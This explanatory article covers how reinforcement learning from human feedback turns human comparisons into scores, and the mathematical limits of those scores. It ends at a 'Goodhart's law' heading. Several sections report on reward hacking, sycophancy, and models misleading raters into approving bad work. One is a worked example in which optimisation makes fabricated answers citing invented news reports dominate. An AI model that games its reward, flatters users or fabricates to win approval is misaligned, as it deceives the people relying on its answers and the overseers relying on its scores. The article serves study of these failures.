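# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: how models are trained on scores, how the scores are gamed, and whether models learn the reasons behind them

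## How human comparisons become a score, and how a model is trained on it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI system on people's judgments of its output. People compare outputs, and a separate network learns from these comparisons to predict which outputs people will prefer, expressing its prediction as a score. Training then adjusts the system so that its outputs score higher. Researchers developed the method on simulated robots and video games and later applied it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which write by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) lists OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2-Chat among the models trained with it.

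Critics make two complaints about RLHF. A model can earn a high score in a way its designers did not intend, which the field calls reward hacking. A model that learns from scores may also learn which answers people approve of without learning why. Both complaints depend on how training converts human judgments into scores and uses those scores to change the model.

### From a question to a preference

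*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, follows one example from PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to different chatbots. Someone asked whether the chatbot knew who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", who had left office in 2018. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred the Ramaphosa answer (A) to the Zuma answer (B).

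Training on human feedback starts with a pretrained model, which has learned to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Given the question, the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation. A plausible continuation could be the right name, an outdated name or another question, since web pages contain all of these. In reinforcement learning, such a model is called a policy, written π(y | x), which is a rule that gives each answer y a probability for a given prompt x. All later training consists of changing those probabilities.

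The usual next step is to show the model good answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a set of models derived from its earlier GPT-3. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers to some 13,000 prompts, then trained GPT-3 to imitate them, a method called supervised fine-tuning. This teaches the model to respond to a question with an answer, but good demonstrations are expensive, and for qualities such as tone or harmlessness there is no single correct text to copy. As Liu and colleagues point out, people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

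The contractors then ranked between four and nine model-written answers for each prompt. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36. OpenAI collected rankings on about 33,000 prompts, and the contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. For each pair, the training data contain the prompt, the winner and the loser. They don't record whether someone chose A for the correct name, the word of caution or its length.

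### The reward model

The network that turns these choices into scores is the reward model. It starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model. Engineers remove the last layer, which produces probabilities for the next token, and substitute a layer that outputs one number, r, for a prompt and a complete answer. To give the number a meaning they need a rule that links scores to choices, and the usual rule is one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons:

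P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.2. The gap is 1, and the sigmoid of 1 is 0.73, so the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73%. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. It is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. After a choice of A, training pushes A's score up and B's score down with a strength of 0.27, the probability the model gave to B. After a choice of B, it pushes the opposite way with a strength of 0.73, because the push is stronger when the model gave the person's choice a lower probability.

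The formula uses only the gap between the two scores, so 101.2 and 100.2 give the same result as 1.2 and 0.2, and a single score means nothing on its own. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero. The gap reflects how often people choose A, not how much better they think it is. If 73 people in 100 choose A, the loss is lowest at a gap of about 1, whether their preference is strong or slight.

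*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares the score to an Elo rating in chess, where the difference between two players' points estimates the chance that one beats the other. Its method also assumes that raters answer at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes even when one option is obviously better. InstructGPT's reward models were 72.4% accurate at predicting the choices of contractors who had supplied their training data, and 69.6% accurate for contractors left out of that data. That is roughly as well as one contractor's choice predicted another's.

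### Training the policy on the score

With a reward model in hand, the developer trains the policy to pursue this objective:

maximise: expected score − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The expectation is over prompts and the answers the policy generates. The reference policy, π_ref, is normally the fine-tuned model this stage starts from. The second term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the policy's own answers. The divergence is zero when the two policies assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy concentrates on answers that were improbable under the reference policy. The constant β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference policy.

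As a simple example, suppose that A and B are the only possible answers, the starting model gives each a probability of 50%, and β is 0.5.

| Probability of A | Expected score | KL divergence | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 1.10 | 0.37 | 0.92 |
| 100% | 1.20 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

A policy that always gives A has the highest score, but it does worse on the objective than one that gives A nine times in ten. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives two purposes for the penalty. It discourages the policy from producing only one kind of output, and it keeps the policy's text close to the text the reward model was trained on, where its scores are most likely to be reliable.

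Real language allows far too many possible answers to tabulate, and because text comes in discrete tokens, engineers cannot directly calculate how a small change in the policy's parameters would alter the score of what it writes. Instead, they use samples to estimate which changes would raise the score, in a policy-gradient update. For example, the policy might write four answers to the question about South Africa, which the reward model scores 1.2, 0.9, 0.2 and −0.3, an average of 0.5. The update makes the first two answers more probable, in proportion to their margins of 0.7 and 0.4 above the average, and the other two less probable, in proportion to their shortfalls of 0.3 and 0.8. The policy then writes new answers and the cycle repeats. Nobody reads the answers at this stage, and InstructGPT's 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning had no human labels.

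Comparing answers within a group is the core of the algorithm group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). *PaperGym* (2026), a paper on training models to plan research, notes that GRPO's single number for the whole sequence treats every token uniformly. When answer A beats the average, the words "Cyril Ramaphosa" and the advice to check a recent source receive the same credit. InstructGPT was trained with an older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far any one update can move the policy. PPO also trains an additional network to estimate the eventual score at each point in the answer. That network can spread credit unevenly over the tokens, but it also learns from only one human-derived number per answer.

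Developers can repeat the whole sequence, gathering comparisons on the newest policy's answers and refitting the reward model. When Christiano and colleagues instead collected comparisons only at the beginning of training, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but never to score them, and kept up extremely long volleys.

### Why developers adopted it

Ordinary reinforcement learning requires someone to write down the reward, which nobody can do for many tasks. There is no obvious formula for a good backflip, but almost anyone can tell which of two clips looks more like one. Christiano and colleagues themselves compared pairs of clips, each a second or two long, of a simulated robot called Hopper. After 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, the robot could perform one backflip after another and land upright each time. In the other experiments,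 on standard robot tasks and Atari games, hired contractors did most of the judging. People had to judge less than 1% of an agent's interactions, because a reward model trained on their comparisons scored the rest. For the Atari games, the researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing.

Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summarisation, a task where written quality matters. They trained models on people's comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, then asked people to choose between the models' summaries and the posters' own. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries. Length accounted for some of this advantage. OpenAI's own account of the work,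 *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, reports that raters tended to prefer longer summaries and that the models drifted to the maximum length allowed. After a correction for length, the preference for a larger, 6.7-billion-parameter model fell from 70% to 65%, so most of the gain remained.

InstructGPT demonstrated the commercial value of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Contractors preferred answers from its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the procedure used less than 2% of the computing and data used for pretraining, and the company made the new models the default for its customers. OpenAI said so little was needed because the training "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had and teaches few new ones.

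The main comparison uses the same kind of human judgment that InstructGPT was trained to satisfy. Contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had. This is fairly good evidence that the model hadn't overfitted to a few people's tastes, though it can't reveal a mistake that most raters share. InstructGPT also did better on other measures. On tasks such as summarisation, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

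### Dropping the separate reward model

RLHF in this form is cumbersome: it trains several networks and has to generate text throughout. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a shortcut. Their method, DPO, begins from a known property of the objective, that the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r / β) and rescales the results to add up to one. Rearranging that relation gives the score in terms of the policy:

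r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The last term is the same for A and B, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one score from the other. The formula then predicts a person's choice using only the policy and the model it started from. The reward model's training loss can therefore be used to train the policy directly, without reinforcement learning.

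In the toy example, A's probability rises from 50% to 88.1% under the best policy, and B's falls from 50% to 11.9%. With β at 0.5, the implicit scores are 0.28 for A and −0.72 for B. The gap between them is 1, so the predicted preference for A is 73%, the same as with the explicit reward model.

Each DPO update raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a larger adjustment when the implicit scores put the pair in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could cause the language model to degenerate. With models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO-based RLHF at controlling the sentiment of text, summarising and single-turn dialogue. DPO's advantage is that it is simpler. It learns from the same prompts and the same chosen and rejected answers, so it can't recover information that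 the comparisons left out. Under mild assumptions, its implicit score can represent any set of preferences that a Bradley–Terry reward model can.

### Who or what gives the score

The grader is whatever assigns the score, and it can be a language model or a program as well as a person or a model of a person. In AI feedback, a language model compares the answers, and people contribute mainly the written instructions for judging them. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answer, for instance against a known solution to a mathematical problem. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes RLVR as the existing RLHF objective with a different source of reward. *SWE-Critix* (2026), for example, trains a model to judge whether a coding agent's work will pass its software tests. Its objective is still expected reward minus β times the KL divergence,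 but the reward is +1 when the model's yes or no matches the test result and −1 when it does not.

A program could check whether an answer about the South African president contains the right name, but it could not easily judge whether the note of caution was helpful. Rubrics are an attempt to score qualities like this. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the procedure. Designers break quality down into explicit criteria, a language model judges each criterion, and the training system combines the verdicts into one number. Designers can read a rubric, unlike a reward model's weights, but the policy's update still depends on the total. Rubrics can also be gamed. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a rubric as another proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designers want, and warns that it can become easier to exploit as the policy adapts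 to it.

Developers now mix these graders according to the task. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) notes that reward models fitted to preferences apply almost anywhere but can be opaque, while automatic checks are reliable but work only when a program can check the answer. Its system adds together rubric scores, an overall judgment and the output of code that checks the response.

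*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes a combination of grading methods on a much larger scale. Simple rules and software tests grade the tasks that are easy to verify. For the rest, DeepSeek replaced the conventional reward model with a generative one, a language model that reasons about each answer and whose training is guided by rubrics. The same network writes answers and grades them, and reinforcement learning trains it to do both. DeepSeek reports that this needs only a minimal set of human annotations. The company trained more than ten specialist models with GRPO, then trained a single model to reproduce their output probabilities. GRPO still requires a number for each answer, so the grader's written reasoning has to end in a score. A network that grades its own answers may also miss the kinds of errors it tends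 to make.

Such systems still use human comparisons, but often at an earlier stage. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) uses them to train a model that writes a rubric for each question. General rubrics written by people predicted human choices between research reports at close to chance accuracy. Rubrics written for each question did much better, and the reward from human preferences accounted for most of the rubric writer's improvement in training.

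### What it would mean to understand the reasons

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to mix household cleaners to make a toxic gas. One answer explains how and the other refuses. A rater picks the refusal because the gas could injure someone. The reward model learns to score such refusals highly, and the policy learns to refuse. Whether the policy has also learned the rater's reason depends on which of three abilities we count as learning it.

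A model may be able to state the reason for its refusal, telling a user who asks that the gas could hurt people. It may also act because of that reason, refusing because of the danger rather than some feature that accompanied danger in the training data. A tester could check this by asking about the same chemicals for a harmless purpose, such as a parent wanting to know which cleaners to store apart. A model that reacts to the names of the chemicals will refuse the parent too. Finally, a model may extend the reason to new cases, declining to help with an equally dangerous procedure of a kind that no rater judged.

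A model can have one of these abilities without the other. Ordinary text contains many warnings about toxic gas, so a model could recite the reason fluently even if a keyword triggers its refusals. Another model could respond to danger reliably but give a muddled explanation of why. Both refuse the original question, so a grader who looks only at the refusal has no reason to score them differently.

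The rater's reason may also come from the instructions more than from the rater. During InstructGPT's training, Ouyang and colleagues prioritised helpfulness, even when a user asked for something potentially harmful, but in the final evaluations they asked contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The same contractor could have favoured the explanation of the gas during training and the refusal during the final evaluations. OpenAI called reliable refusal an open research problem when it released the models.

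### Tractable and fundamental problems

Better instructions might fix that kind of inconsistency, but other defects would remain however well developers ran the method. Casper and colleagues divide the known problems of RLHF into tractable ones, which better methodology could reasonably address within RLHF, and fundamental ones, which only a method that is no longer a form of RLHF could overcome.

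The survey covers 13 tractable problems and 10 fundamental ones. The tractable problems include careless mistakes by raters, unrepresentative groups of raters and the loss of variety in a model's output. Two of the fundamental problems are that people cannot judge performance well on difficult tasks and that a model can mislead them into approving bad work. The reward model has the largest share of fundamental problems, with four out of five: a reward function is a poor fit for one person's values, a single function cannot represent a diverse society, a reward model can generalise badly even from correct labels, and optimising an imperfect proxy leads to reward hacking.

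Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the line between tractable and fundamental problems is not sharp. They class careless mistakes as tractable although nobody can eliminate them. Sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy, appears in both categories, under raters' biases (tractable) and under the ease of misleading people (fundamental). The distinction also depends on their definition of RLHF as collecting human feedback, fitting a reward model and optimising a policy against it. They call a problem "fundamental" if it is a limit of that method, even if another method could solve it. A developer who replaces raters with software tests is no longer using RLHF in this sense and may avoid the weaknesses of human judgment on hard tasks. But a policy can learn to pursue the wrong goal even when every reward in training was correct, whether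 the rewards came from tests or people.

One fundamental problem is that the forms of feedback that are easy to collect carry little information. In an example from Casper and colleagues, raters always value action A at 1. They value action B at 10 in the 40% of cases where they notice its value, but it appears worthless to them in the other 60%. Comparisons will favour A because raters prefer it 60% of the time, even though their own valuations of B average 4. Written feedback could convey far more, including why one answer is better, and OpenAI mentioned such explanations as a research direction in its account of the summarisation work. But fitting a reward model to free text is hard, and methods that train a policy on written feedback without a reward model don't count as RLHF under Casper and colleagues' definition.

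## Mathematical limits on what a single score can record

More data can make up for some of the information that comparisons leave out, but some stays missing however many comparisons people make. Some goals also can't be expressed as a single number.

### How much information a comparison carries

A choice between two answers has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit, the information in one toss of a fair coin. Mistakes reduce this. Suppose either answer is equally likely to be the better one, and a labeller picks the worse one with probability e. Each label then carries 1 − H(e) bits, where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) is the uncertainty that remains because of the mistakes. At an error rate of 27%, H is 0.84 and the label carries about 0.16 bit. (InstructGPT's contractors disagreed with one another on about 27% of comparisons, which is a different quantity. If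 they erred independently, that much disagreement implies an error rate of 16% and 0.36 bit per label.)

A ranking carries less information than its number of pairwise comparisons suggests. There are 24 ways to order four answers, so a ranking of four carries at most 4.6 bits, although it yields six comparisons. A ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons but carries at most 18.5 bits. Even if every ranking had covered nine answers, the rankings OpenAI collected on 33,000 prompts would fit into about 76 kilobytes.

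Training the policy on a score also limits how much information it receives. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) sets out the usual calculation. Pretraining computes a loss on every token, which can supply up to log V bits per token for a vocabulary of V tokens, or about 17 bits if V is 100,000. A pass-or-fail reward supplies at most one bit for an entire answer, which can be thousands of tokens long. A reward model gives a finer-grained score, but that score can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons and the pretrained network already held.

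A label also leaves out the rater's reasons. Suppose two people compare the chatbot answers about the South African president. One knows that Cyril Ramaphosa holds the office and finds the advice to check a recent source patronising. The other doesn't know who the president is but likes the advice. Both choose the Ramaphosa answer, the first despite the advice and the second because of it, and the dataset gains two identical rows.

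### Different rewards that fit the same comparisons

Suppose the first rater awards 2 points for the right name and deducts 1 for the caution, while the second awards nothing for the name and 1 point for the caution. Both give the Ramaphosa answer 1 point and the Zuma answer 0, so the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that each will prefer the Ramaphosa answer 73% of the time. Repeating the comparison a thousand times would not tell the raters apart. They differ on a pair that nobody has judged, the Ramaphosa answer with and without its caution. The formula predicts that the first rater would choose the version without the caution 73% of the time, and the second 27%.

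Sparse data is the cause here, since collecting that extra comparison would settle the question. But real answers differ in many ways at once, and raters see only a tiny fraction of the possible pairs. Many reward functions fit the data, so the reward model's scores on the remaining pairs depend on which one its training happened to reach and on what the network learned in pretraining.

Another ambiguity remains even with unlimited data. Since only the gap between two scores matters, a developer could add 100 to the score of every answer to the South Africa question and subtract 5 from every answer about household cleaners without changing any comparison. Adding any other function of the prompt would also leave the comparisons unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two rewards that differ only in this way have the same best policy under the KL-penalised objective, so the ambiguity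 does no harm in training. But scores for different prompts aren't comparable. An answer can win its comparison whether both answers are terrible or both are excellent, so a developer can't treat a score of 1.0 as "good enough" for every prompt.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test for when such ambiguity matters. The test groups together all the rewards that would produce the same data. The ambiguity is harmless if every reward in a group leads to the same result in the intended use. Otherwise, even infinite data can't guarantee the right result. Later processing doesn't help, because a policy computed from the reward inherits its ambiguity.

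Raters' limited attention creates an ambiguity that fails this test. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models a rater's choice as

log-odds of choosing an answer = default + attention × difference in value

The log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio of the two choices' probabilities, and in the Bradley–Terry model it equals the gap in scores. The difference in value is what the rater would conclude after careful thought, and the default covers habits such as favouring a familiar format. If raters divide evenly between two reports, the reports may be about equally good, which Xing calls "hard because close", or one may contain a serious flaw that raters rarely notice, which Xing calls "hard because hidden". The standard model assigns both cases a small score gap.

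When attention is low, the number of labels needed to find the better answer grows with the inverse square of attention. Halving attention quadruples the number of labels needed, and with no attention, no number is enough. Xing also proves that, without restrictions on defaults and attention, any reward is consistent with any set of choice probabilities. More votes of the same kind would only measure the even split more precisely. Other kinds of evidence, such as response times and gaze, could help, and Xing illustrates what these two add to the choices using data from a perceptual task.

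### How one score combines people who disagree

Developers usually pool the comparisons of many raters. These comparisons can depend on "hidden context", which Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) define in *Distributional Preference Learning* as anything that affects a rater's choice but is not part of the reward model's input, such as who the rater is or which instructions the rater was following. They prove that if one score per answer is fitted to the pool, the scores rank answers by a voting rule called Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another answer.

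Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each answer wins and the Bradley–Terry scores that best fit these choices, with A's score set to zero.

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 | 0 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 | 0.31 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 | −1.24 |

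A majority prefers A to each alternative, yet B has the highest score because everyone prefers B to C. (Siththaranjan and colleagues' formula also compares each answer with itself, which doesn't change the order.) The fitted scores imply that 58% of people would choose B over A, but only 40% do. If the starting policy gives each answer a third of the probability and β is 0.5, the best policy gives B 63% and A 34%.

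Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. When the loss is at its minimum, each answer's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate. B's predicted rates are 58% against A and 82% against C, which average 70%, as in the table. Raising an answer's score always raises its average predicted win rate, so the answer that wins more often on average must have the higher score. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a score that can vary freely for each answer. A real reward model has neither, so its ranking may differ from Borda count.

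The rule has some odd properties. C is nobody's favourite, but without it A would win by 0.6 to 0.4. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models generate many paraphrases of the same answer, and Borda count is sensitive to near-duplicates. If three paraphrases of A are added and raters are evenly split among the versions, A overtakes B by 0.54 to 0.52, although nobody has changed their mind. Raters can also gain by misreporting their views. If the 60% who like A best ranked B last, A would win.

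B is a defensible winner, since nobody ranks it last and 40% of raters rank A last. Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers over ones that split opinion, which critics say can reward blandness. The more serious objection is that developers adopt this rule without deciding to, and a small change in data handling can replace it with another. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers reduce split votes to the majority's verdict before fitting the reward model. That produces the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many pairwise majorities they win and puts A first.

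Because votes don't record how strongly people feel, a majority's mild preference can also outweigh a minority's great need. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot, most of whose users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and each loses 1 point of satisfaction from seeing the information, while each low-income student gains 10. The average effect is a gain of 1.2 points, but 80% of the votes go against including the information. If low-income students gained only 1 point, the average effect would be a loss of 0.6, but the votes would be the same.

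No method that uses only the votes can distinguish these two cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, even unlimited comparisons can't recover the ranking by average benefit. A single score could represent that average, but the comparisons don't contain enough information to determine it. The fitted ranking does match the ranking by average benefit in some cases, such as when hidden context acts like random noise with the same well-behaved distribution for every answer.

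The reversal between A and B can occur even when everyone has the same values. In one of Xing's examples, every rater would, on reflection, value A at 2, B at 1 and C at 0, but the difference between B and C is much easier to notice. About 60% choose A over B, 60% choose A over C, and 88% choose B over C. The majority chooses the more valuable option in every pair, but the fitted scores still rank B first.

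No set of scores can match all of these choices exactly. The log-odds are 0.4 for A over B and 2.0 for B over C, so scores that matched both would put A ahead of C by 2.4, which means 92% of people would choose A over C. Xing applied this consistency test to votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two chatbots' answers, and found inconsistencies too large to be sampling noise, so no set of scores can fit those votes exactly either. Uneven attention could explain the inconsistencies, but so could differences in taste.

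### Whether any goal fits a single number

Could one number represent what people want if they could report it perfectly? The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected total of a scalar reward. In "Reward is Enough" (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton made the related but different claim that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. For example, an agent rewarded for each round pebble it collects might have to learn about tides, use tools and persuade people to help. They also held that a scalar can represent conflicting objectives as a weighted combination.

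In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply that weighting rules out some reasonable compromises. Suppose a developer can build a chatbot that scores 10 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, one that scores 0 and 10, or one that scores 4 on both. With any weights that add up to one, at least one of the extreme chatbots gets 5 or more, while the balanced one gets 4. A different single number, the lower of each chatbot's two scores, would select the balanced one.

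Their example of lexicographic ordering, in which one objective has absolute priority, is harder to answer. If safety always comes first and helpfulness only breaks ties, and both are scored in whole points from 0 to 10, the formula 1,000 × safety + helpfulness gives the right order. It fails once outcomes are uncertain, because it gives safety a large weight rather than absolute priority. It would accept a one-in-a-million chance of losing a point of safety in return for one more point of helpfulness.

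Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, identify exactly which preferences a scalar reward can express. Four of their five conditions come from the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty:

- Completeness: for any two prospects, the designer prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: a designer who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z.
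- Independence: mixing X and Y with the same chance of some third outcome doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.

The fifth, temporal γ-indifference, concerns rewards given step by step. It requires that putting the same step before two futures multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor that depends only on that step. Bowling and colleagues prove that a reward based on the latest step alone can express a goal if and only if all five conditions hold. When the score covers a whole answer, as it normally does in RLHF, the first four are enough.

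While absolute priority for safety violates continuity, a cap on harm can violate independence. Suppose a developer wants the most helpful model that gives harmful answers at most 1% of the time. Model X is very helpful but harmful 2% of the time, and model Y is less helpful but harmful only 0.5% of the time, so the developer prefers Y. The developer then decides to send half of all users to a third model, which is dull but never harmful. Combining it with X gives harmful answers 1% of the time, which is within the cap, and is more helpful than combining it with Y, so the developer now prefers the combination with X. Bowling and colleagues use a similar reversal to show why constrained goals can't always be represented by a scalar.

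Completeness is open to dispute too. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes that the reward hypothesis excludes goals whose parts are incomparable or have no common measure. Groups can also violate transitivity even when each member satisfies it. If a third of the raters rank three answers A > B > C, another third rank them B > C > A, and the rest rank them C > A > B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, so the fitted scores for all three answers are equal.

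Some goals concern a model's behaviour as a whole. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that no step-by-step reward can express certain tasks. Bowling and colleagues discuss one such case, in which an agent must take different actions in two places, but it doesn't matter which action it takes in which place. Judging the whole sequence of actions solves this, but a similar problem can arise across conversations. A developer may accept either British or American spelling as long as the chatbot always uses the same one, and a score that covers one conversation at a time can't express that preference.

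*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022), however, notes that if the goal is one specific behaviour, a suitable reward always exists: +1 for the desired action and −1 for anything else. This is of little practical help, because writing such a reward requires knowing the right action in every situation. But it does show that a scalar can teach correct behaviour even when it can't express everything the designer cares about. Vamplew and colleagues argue, more practically, that separate scores make problems easier to diagnose. A total of 7 could be 5 for helpfulness and 2 for safety or the reverse, and a developer who keeps the two scores separate can see which trade-off went wrong and change it.

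### What more data or a better model can recover

The usual reply to the argument from bits is that developers collect many labels. Repeated labels do correct for careless slips. If labellers err independently 27% of the time, the majority of 11 labels on the same pair is right 95% of the time. But repetition doesn't help with a flaw that most raters miss, and to tell apart the possible reasons for a preference, a developer needs varied pairs more than repeated ones.

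Pretraining also reduces how much information the labels have to supply. Picking one concept out of 1,024 that a model already has takes 10 bits, which about 63 labels could provide at 0.16 bit each if none of them were redundant. OpenAI's remark that RLHF "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had is consistent with this. The investment firm Bridgewater (2026) describes a training method for verifiable rewards in which the final model has to compress to a few kilobytes. This doesn't show that a few kilobytes of reward were enough to find that model, because it learns from a larger teacher that has no such limit and supplies guidance on every token. When two concepts fit the labels equally well, as "correct" and "cautious" do in the South African example, the choice between them depends on the model's existing leanings, which may not match the rater's reason.

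A learned score can also vary its trade-offs with context, which a fixed weighted sum can't do. A reward model can give points for caution in answers to medical questions and deduct points for it in answers to trivia questions. In a passage quoted in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Silver and Sutton have since proposed going further, with a neural network that would still output a scalar but compute it from signals that suit the user's goal, such as heart rate and sleep for someone who wants to get fit, or exam results for someone learning Spanish. A learned score can adapt only to context in its input, so a reward model could learn to reward Pell Grant information for a student who mentions money worries, but not for an equally poor student who doesn't.

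Siththaranjan and colleagues tested how much of the loss comes from using a single number. In their dataset, raters had judged half of the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, and the reward model's input didn't show which. They then used reward models to score pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on the helpfulness half scored the harmful answer higher 52% of the time. One trained only on the harmlessness half did so 4% of the time, but it judged helpfulness no better than chance. A model trained on both halves scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time.

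The researchers then trained a model on the same combined comparisons to output a range of possible scores for each answer. Ranking answers by the low end of that range cut the harmful preferences to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. They tested reward models, not chatbots trained on them. The comparisons evidently contained signs of the conflict that a single score had hidden by averaging. Raters' standards may conflict on an answer with a wide range, but a developer would have to read the answer or ask the raters to find out what those standards were.

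## Mathematical results on maximising an imperfect score

A score can match people's judgments of ordinary answers and still be badly wrong about unusual ones. Training favours high-scoring answers, so it can make those unusual answers common. How far training shifts the policy towards high scores depends on β, the strength of the KL penalty, and for any β we can work out the optimal policy exactly.

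### The best policy for a given score

For a single prompt, the KL-penalised objective is the sum over all answers of π(y) × [r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))]. The policy that maximises it is the one DPO relies on, which Liu and colleagues write as:

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

Z is the total of π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β) over all answers. To see why no other policy does better, rearrange the formula as DPO does, which gives r(y) = β log(π\*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Put that into the objective, and π_ref cancels:

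objective = β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the objective is highest when π equals π\*.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot who the South African president is, and the starting model has three possible answers. It says it doesn't know 70% of the time, correctly names Cyril Ramaphosa 29% of the time, and names the wrong person and cites an invented news report 1% of the time. The reward model learned from comparisons in which people liked answers with sources, so it scores these answers 0, 1 and 3. Their true values are 0, 1 and −1.

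| Policy | Ignorance | Correct | Fabricated | Expected score | Expected true value | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70% | 29% | 1% | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0 |
| β = 2 | 57% | 39% | 4% | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| β = 1 | 41% | 47% | 12% | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| β = 0.5 | 10% | 31% | 59% | 2.07 | −0.28 | 2.21 |

At first the policy mostly replaces admissions of ignorance with correct answers, and both averages rise. But halving β squares the factor exp(r / β). Going from β = 1 to β = 0.5 raises the correct answer's factor from 2.7 to 7.4 and the fabricated answer's from 20 to 403, so the fabricated answer comes to dominate while the expected score keeps rising.

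The expected true value peaks at 0.37, when β is about 1.34. As β falls, it changes in proportion to the covariance between score and true value among the policy's current answers. That covariance is 0.17 at the start, zero at the peak and −0.18 at β = 1. The score is a useful guide to the starting model's answers but becomes misleading because the answers change.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) use conditions of this kind to decide when to stop. They study methods that leave the model unchanged, sample several answers and use the score to choose among them. Their procedure estimates where the peak lies from a batch of answers that have both the ordinary score and a more trusted one, because a developer who sees only the ordinary score cannot locate it.

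They also state a theorem that the expected true value has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. This holds when true value rises with the score up to some point and falls beyond it, which is the case people usually worry about. But the theorem is stated for any bounded true value, which is too broad. If answers in successive quarters of the score scale have true values of 0, 6, 2 and 3, the expected true value rises, dips slightly and rises again as selection gets stronger.

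### Goodhart's law

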